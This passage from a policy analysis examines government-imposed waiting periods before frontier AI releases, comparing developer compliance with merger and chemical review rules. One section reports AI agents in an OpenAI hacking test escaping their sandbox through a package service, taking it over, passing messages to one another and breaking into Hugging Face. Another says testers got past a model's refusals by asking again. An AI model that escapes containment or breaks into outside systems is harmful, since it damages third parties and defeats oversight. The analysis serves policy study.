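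Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the capability, as a notice period does for one company's model. Forecasters can lengthen it by identifying the capability sooner, so that preparation starts before the model is finished. In the worked example, a warning 60 days before the government's window opens would be worth more than a longer window, as long as defenders could act on it without the model. They often can. For example, a utility doesn't need Mythos 5 to replace equipment that no longer gets security updates.

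Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. AI could advance so fast that several threats arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. The 2026 figures make this worry more serious, because a lag of 4 to 7 months is a short time to rebuild the security of hospitals and power companies and a very short time to develop a vaccine. Her argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

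### Better access for defenders

Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restriction is useful but argue that defenders can easily waste the time it gives them. They compare this risk to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because the vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few elderly people had taken them.

In 2025 work for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Ee and Kraprayoon introduced the term "differential access" for favouring defenders in access to AI. They also proposed that a small coalition of "keystone defenders", possibly including Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, test and patch widely used software. All three joined Project Glasswing a year later. Ee and Kraprayoon now regard such a coalition as a start, because its members already had some of the best security teams in the world.

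The worked example shows why a small coalition isn't enough. If the partners run only 40% of the exposed systems and repair those at the faster rate, 65% of all systems are still exposed after 90 days. Even if the partners repaired everything they run, at least 60% would remain exposed. Bringing in more organisations would then reduce exposure more than extending the period.

Ee and Kraprayoon would first decide whom to help. They could start with cloud and security companies, which have many customers, or with sectors where a failure would have serious consequences, beginning with energy, water, transport and communications. The model would then have to be turned into a tool those organisations can use. National laboratories could test it on digital copies of industrial control systems, where a mistake does no damage. Finally, engineers would have to install it on site, since a small utility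 can't compete with banks for skilled staff. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on a programme of this kind for hospitals.

They want the government to lead this work because security vendors earn little from small, fragmented customers. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* likewise calls the companies' own programmes important but limited in scope, and proposes a federal one. R Street argues instead that finding and patching flaws protects people more than sorting users into tiers. R Street is right that patching removes the danger, but defenders who get a strong model before attackers do can find more of the flaws in time. The case for tiers is weakest where there are too few people to write and install patches, as in many open-source projects.

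### What waiting costs

Customers lose the benefits of a model while they wait, including those who would have used it for medicine or ordinary programming. Outsiders also find it harder to check a developer's claims about a model they can't use. Ee and Kraprayoon list both drawbacks, along with a sharper division between those who have AI and those who don't. That division also exists between countries. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI received Mythos Preview and the EU was offered it, while most of the world had no access to models of this kind.

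Developers lose some of their lead over rivals. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of the time before a downloadable equivalent appears, and a 90-day wait uses up three quarters. The loss is mainly commercial, because the developer can still improve the model and use it internally. It also falls unevenly. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, former Biden White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the US framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

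Each organisation that holds a restricted model is another place from which someone could steal access or leak the findings. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each has a 0.1% chance of a serious leak in any 30 days. With 40 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in 30 days is about 4%. With 200 organisations over 90 days, it is about 45%. Wider and longer access helps defenders most, but it also makes a leak more likely. Closing a stolen account limits the damage but doesn't recover a list of unpatched flaws that has already been taken.

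Whether a waiting period is worth these drawbacks depends on how much harm an immediate release would do. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April, citing GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month with little visible change. After "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in tools such as GitLab, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it".

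Neither the calm month nor the rush of disclosures in October settles the question. An attacker needs several more steps after finding a flaw, so harm could take longer than a month to appear, and many of the disclosures may have come from defenders doing routine work. Also, if the lag in Barry's index is measured from GLM-5.3's release, that model matched the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights will be a better test.

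### Open-weight and foreign models

A government can only hold back models that developers submit to it. The US framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer theirs. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two families of Chinese open models. Officials have considered measures such as trade restrictions and an advisory against using Chinese models, but these would mostly affect law-abiding American companies, because criminals could still download the weights.

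Defenders also can't rely on the safeguards in such models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks.

Foreign governments and companies may also have strong unreleased models. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has hacking models comparable to the American ones or will have them in slightly less than a year. A notice period for an American model still helps, because testing it shows defenders what to expect from foreign models. But defenders have to be ready by the time those models catch up, even if the American developer agrees to wait longer.

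### Internal use and the Hugging Face breach

A period that counts back from release offers no protection against a model that the developer uses only internally. Such a model was mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and cut the test environment off from the internet.

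On 8 July AI agents running on these models began to get out through a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, found login credentials that its users had exposed online, and broke into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

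Agents had been leaving one another messages in the same software service since May and had taken control of it by late June. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these earlier signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The US access window could not have prevented this. The prototype had no planned release from which to count back 30 days. The government did review GPT-5.6 Sol, but officials had reportedly cleared it by 7 July, and it went on general sale two days later, before the break-in. More testing could have increased the risk, since the accident happened during a test with the safeguards off, as AISI's own accident did later that month. A requirement to report incidents would have been more useful, but Axios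 reports that the US framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that a model causes before release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful). The wait comes before internal use rather than before release, so it covers a stage that the US order misses. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had escaped, so two weeks could be enough to catch a similar problem if somebody is watching. But the wait applies to only one kind of internal use, and a test like OpenAI's could go ahead during it.

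### Abilities found after release

Even a good test before release can miss what users later get a model to do. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try special techniques to improve their performance. Users can keep trying such techniques for years. On 29 October, two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn Firefox fixes that hadn't yet shipped into exploits, but by then nobody could recall the model. Continued testing after release is most useful for hosted models, because their developers can still act on the results.

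## When do developers keep to a notice period set by government?

AI developers have kept their promises to governments unevenly. They have been most reliable when a promise required little of them or was written into an agreement with a named agency. No developer has faced a fixed legal waiting period before a release, so the best evidence on how companies treat one comes from other industries, especially from waiting periods before mergers.

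### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

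Companies scored highest where keeping a promise suited them anyway. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. The average score for protecting model weights, which costs money and which customers can't see, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, which they earned through their 2024 testing agreements with what is now CAISI.

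A company can get a low score for keeping its practices secret as well as for neglecting its commitments. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences. The wording was also vague enough that the two people scoring each answer initially disagreed on about a quarter of them. Nobody was monitoring the companies, so the scores can't show whether signing the commitments changed how any of them behaved.

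### Promises to AISI

The British government asked for something closer to an access window. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to their models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit, a larger group of companies backed a plan for testing models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI among them.

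In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, with no time set aside for AISI. Its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta said that, as an American company, it should have to follow only American rules. People at other companies worried about leaked trade secrets and late launches. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, concluded from the story in its newsletter that companies can't be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

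UK AISI gave a more favourable account, describing "real engagement" from the leading companies on testing before release. But it declined to name the companies or models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Readers of the Center's newsletter also pointed out that no one had published the terms of the Bletchley agreement. Outsiders could therefore see that access had been patchy, but not whether any company had broken the agreement.

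The next dispute involved Google, the only company reported to have cooperated. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and others had pledged in writing to publish their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether government institutes had taken part in testing. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. It published a short card 22 days later and the details of the tests on 28 April. According to Fortune (2025), the model almost certainly fell under Google's White House commitments too.

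Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind replied that it had kept its commitments and that AISI was among its testers. It then told TIME that AISI had received the model only after the release. Giving AISI the model at that point is consistent with the Seoul pledge, which concerned disclosure, but not with the plan for testing before release that Google had backed at Bletchley.

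Much of this argument was about what counts as a release, and each company had decided for itself whether its promise applied. Google's head of product for Gemini had called the March version "experimental" and said a model card would come with the full launch. Yet days earlier Google had given the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI made a similar argument when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, calling it "not a frontier model".

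### The US duty to report

For about a year, the United States also had a compulsory rule. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require information from companies developing the most powerful models. The Commerce Department sent those companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed regular reports (Federal Register, 2024). A company planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would have to tell the department, then answer its questions about security and safety tests within 30 days.

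Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. All or virtually all models then in use were below the model threshold. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, a person who wilfully failed to report faced a fine of at most $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) noted that the public knew little about how the confidential exchanges had worked, and there are no compliance figures. Even perfect compliance would be weak evidence of whether developers would keep to a waiting period, because the reports Commerce proposed would not have delayed any release, and Commerce estimated that the paperwork would take all the companies together only 5,000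 hours a year.

### A simple model of waiting

Waiting costs far more than reporting. A developer that cares only about money will wait if

c × d + L ≤ p × F + B

A developer will keep to the notice period only if F, the penalty for releasing early, is at least (c × d + L − B) / p. Here c is the cost of each day's delay, d is the number of days, L is the expected cost of leaks from the government or its partners, B is the value of any benefits from complying, and p is the chance that the government imposes the penalty.

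As an invented example, suppose a delay costs a developer $20 million a day, the chance of enforcement is 50%, and there are no leaks or benefits. A 30-day delay then costs $600 million, so the penalty must reach $1.2 billion to deter early release. For a 90-day delay, it must reach $3.6 billion.

Suppose that $15 million of the daily cost comes from customers who go to a rival, and $5 million from sales that no company makes during the wait. If every rival has to wait equally long at the same stage, the developer no longer loses the $15 million.

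| Days | Do rivals wait too? | Cost of waiting | Penalty needed at a 50% chance of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| 30 | Yes | $150 million | $300 million |
| 90 | No | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 90 | Yes | $450 million | $900 million |

With these numbers, a 90-day period that binds every company is easier to enforce than a 30-day period that binds only one. The likelihood of enforcement matters just as much. If it falls from 50% to 10%, the penalty needed to make one company wait 30 days while its rivals are free to release rises from $1.2 billion to $6 billion.

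Current penalties mostly fall short of these amounts. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be tiny compared with a delay costing $600 million. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover would reach $1.2 billion only for a company with turnover of at least $40 billion. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day for disobeying an order would be half the daily cost of obeying it, unless officials could count several violations at once. That penalty would be enough if rivals had to wait too, but an order under the bill would apply to only one developer's model.

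Developers also care about their reputation, their staff and the harm a model might do, which makes them more willing to wait than the formula implies. But what they lose by waiting another day varies, and it is highest when a rival is about to launch. A developer that has waited three weeks may therefore have its strongest reason to stop waiting in the fourth.

### Thirty days for mergers

Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must report large deals and then usually wait 30 days before closing them. Congress passed the law because companies often completed a merger before officials had studied it, and courts were often unwilling to break up the merged company afterwards. The argument for reviewing an open-weight model before its release is similar, because a release is also hard to undo.

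Officials who need to know more can issue a "second request" for documents. Once both companies have substantially complied, officials have another 30 days to act. If they don't, the companies may go ahead.

The *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, from the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, suggests that nearly everyone complies. Companies reported 2,006 deals that year. The agencies also received 31 late filings for deals that companies had already closed, equal to about 1.5% of the number reported. They went to court for penalties three times. These figures leave out undetected violations, but a large merger is hard to hide, and the agencies follow the news and hear from competitors.

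The fine is small compared with the deals. It is at most $53,088 a day, so a company that ignored the whole 30-day wait would pay up to about $1.6 million, while the average reported deal was worth about $1.3 billion. Other consequences must matter more. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that courts can order a company to comply and can extend its waiting period. The agencies can also sue to stop the merger. Waiting also does companies little harm. Officials issued second requests, which extend the wait, in only 2.1% of eligible cases, so most companies can plan on a single month, and a competitor usually can't take their deal from them in that time.

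Some companies wait until the permitted date to close a deal but break the rule in other ways. The owners of two oil companies, XCL and Verdun, took over much of the daily business of a third, EP Energy, before Verdun's $1.4 billion purchase of it had closed. The three companies paid $5.6 million in penalties. An AI developer could similarly postpone its public launch while using the model heavily itself. In another case, still in court, the Justice Department accuses the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents and sometimes not filing at all. The maximum penalty exceeds $650 million because it grows with each day of violation.

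### Ninety days for new chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it begins making a new chemical, and it faces civil penalties for each day of a violation. The agency can extend its review by up to 90 days. Until 2016, the company could start production if the agency hadn't acted by the deadline. Since then, it has had to wait for the agency's decision, even if the agency misses the deadline and must refund the company's fee.

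Both laws set a review period in days, but if officials haven't responded when it ends, a merger can proceed while a new chemical stays off the market. The chemicals rule gives reviewers as long as they need, but the company bears most of the burden of their delays, much as researchers do under the 2026 pathogen policy. For an AI model that might lose its lead in four months, such a delay could be worse than the review period itself.

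### What makes a developer wait

A developer has to know that the rule applies to it. The merger trigger is a published dollar value, which a company can check by itself. In the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, however, the companies could choose a convenient reading of "release" or "frontier". Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that commitments specify both the goal and what would count as evidence of meeting it. A developer cannot check by itself whether its model meets the classified threshold in the June 2026 order. It can ask whether the model is covered, but this does more to help developers that want to comply than to constrain those that don't.

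The end date matters because a developer has to budget for the delay it might face. Suppose, in the invented example, that there is an even chance of officials extending the period from 30 days to 90. The expected delay is then 60 days, and the expected cost doubles to $1.2 billion, even if officials never extend the period. A fixed end date with release as the default avoids this increase, but testing might not be finished by then.

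Covering all developers equally does the most to reduce what each one loses by waiting, but it is the hardest condition to meet. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a voluntary system can't bind a developer that doesn't want to be bound. The White House commitments had this problem even among companies that signed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, averaged 74% on the commitments, while the other signatories averaged 41%. Small groups can sometimes keep to a pause without a law, as the 39 flu researchers did when they extended their 60-day pause to a year, but those researchers weren't losing customers to one another.

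Companies worried about confidentiality in 2024, and the issue was still unsettled when Trump signed the 2026 order. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to study the terms, which were still to be negotiated, before agreeing. Foreign developers would have the added concern of handing an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. The Defense Production Act was more specific than the order. It set the same maximum penalty for an official who wilfully disclosed a company's confidential information as for a company that refused to provide it.

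Clark's 2024 complaint was about practicality, and testers have since become faster. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Merger officials manage their workload by examining only a few deals closely. AI testers have fewer models to examine but can't clear most of them on paperwork alone. If testers lack the staff to finish on time, developers will either wait longer than they agreed to or release before the results arrive.

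Sanctions other than fines can also persuade companies to comply. Within 90 days, software makers fixed about 85% of the flaws that Project Zero reported to them, and the only threat was publication. The merger fine is small, but a court can block or undo the deal. Companies expect both of these sanctions to be carried out. The $10,000 fine for withholding an AI report would not have deterred a large developer, although the possibility of prison might have deterred its executives.

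Rewards can make up for a modest penalty. Merger officials used to grant most requests to close a deal early if they saw no problem with it, including 1,107 of 1,507 requests in fiscal year 2019. They suspended this practice in February 2021 and restored it four years later, as the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* explains. Companies still reported more than 3,000 deals in each of the two fiscal years after 2020, so they don't seem to need the reward to comply. An early end to the notice period would be worth more to an AI developer, for whom each day is expensive. It would also give the developer a reason to hand over working access and documents on the first day.

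### Government contracts

For the largest American developers, the main reward for keeping to a notice period is federal business. In the invented example, contracts worth $400 million in profit would reduce the penalty needed for a 30-day wait from $1.2 billion to $400 million. The contracts would make much less difference to a 90-day wait, which would still require a penalty of $2.8 billion.

Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that government purchasing could make the June framework compulsory without a licensing requirement. Congress could write it into procurement law, as it did when it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. The White House could put it into the rules for federal contracts. Even without a general rule, a single agency could rate bidders higher for taking part. Such an optional advantage can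 turn into a requirement. FedRAMP, a security review for cloud services, started as guidance, became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and was later written into law.

Federal purchasing also puts pressure on developers that don't sell to the government directly. A federal contractor that builds a product on another company's model may have to promise that the model meets the government's terms, and will then demand the same promise from the developer. Agencies have their own reasons to favour a reviewed model, because most can't test a model's hacking abilities themselves and none wants to choose one that causes a disaster.

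Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that the government could also take business away from a developer. A court temporarily blocked the federal ban on Anthropic's technology, but Tillipman notes that every other leading developer had by then seen the consequences of defying the government.

Contracts are a more precise tool than export controls, since the government can withhold a contract without cutting off a model's users around the world. But they work only on companies that want government business, and a Chinese developer of open-weight models has none to lose. Contracts also make unfair treatment harder to challenge, because a losing bidder can contest the terms it sees but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind them.

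### Did companies comply in 2026 out of agreement or fear?

The table applies the conditions to the three best-documented cases, with the merger rule for comparison.

| Condition | US mergers | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | Yes, mainly deal value | No published standard | No published standard | Classified threshold |
| Fixed end | Yes, unless there is a second request | No | No, only a prediction of a couple of weeks | A 30-day maximum before release to partners |
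| Rivals covered | Yes, above the same threshold | No | Only by accident, while Fable 5 was offline | Leading closed US models, reportedly |
| Confidentiality | Yes, by law | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public |
| Testers able to answer in time | Usually | No, the concern arose after release | Yes, within 13 days | Apparently |
| Credible sanction | Yes | Yes, a binding directive | Implied, since controls had just hit Anthropic | Implied |
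| Reward | Sometimes an early end | Little, as Anthropic was already fighting a federal ban | Federal business and a wide release | Federal business |

The companies complied in all three cases, even though the cases met few of the conditions that make merger law work. A sanction was the only condition present in all three, which supports the view that fear of it was much of the reason they complied. Anthropic clearly complied with its directive because it had to. According to David Sacks, it had refused when officials only asked.

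OpenAI's motives are harder to separate. Within days of the order's signing, and before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, OpenAI said it would give the government early access, and Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Fear of export controls on models can't explain OpenAI's early support, because nobody had yet used them this way. Fear of losing federal business could explain it, and so could a wish to help write the rules and head off stricter ones. OpenAI had also let the US institute test its models since 2024, when it had much less to fear.

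OpenAI accepted the GPT-5.6 preview two weeks after Anthropic had lost its models. At the example's $20 million a day, waiting 13 days would have cost OpenAI $260 million. If it had launched immediately and faced a 50% chance of losing the model for 19 days, as Anthropic did, the expected loss would have been $190 million in delayed business, plus any damage to customers' trust from an abrupt shutdown. A company could reasonably choose the preview on those odds without agreeing with the policy. Waiting may also have cost much less than $260 million, since OpenAI still had to finish its own testing.

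The government's review may not have delayed GPT-6 Astra any further, because OpenAI was already delaying the model. Anthropic's apparent compliance with the September request about AISI is similar in that it didn't require Anthropic to postpone a launch.

None of these cases tested whether a developer would wait when it had the most to lose by waiting. In such a case, the developer would have finished its own safety work, a rival would be about to launch, and officials would still want two more weeks.
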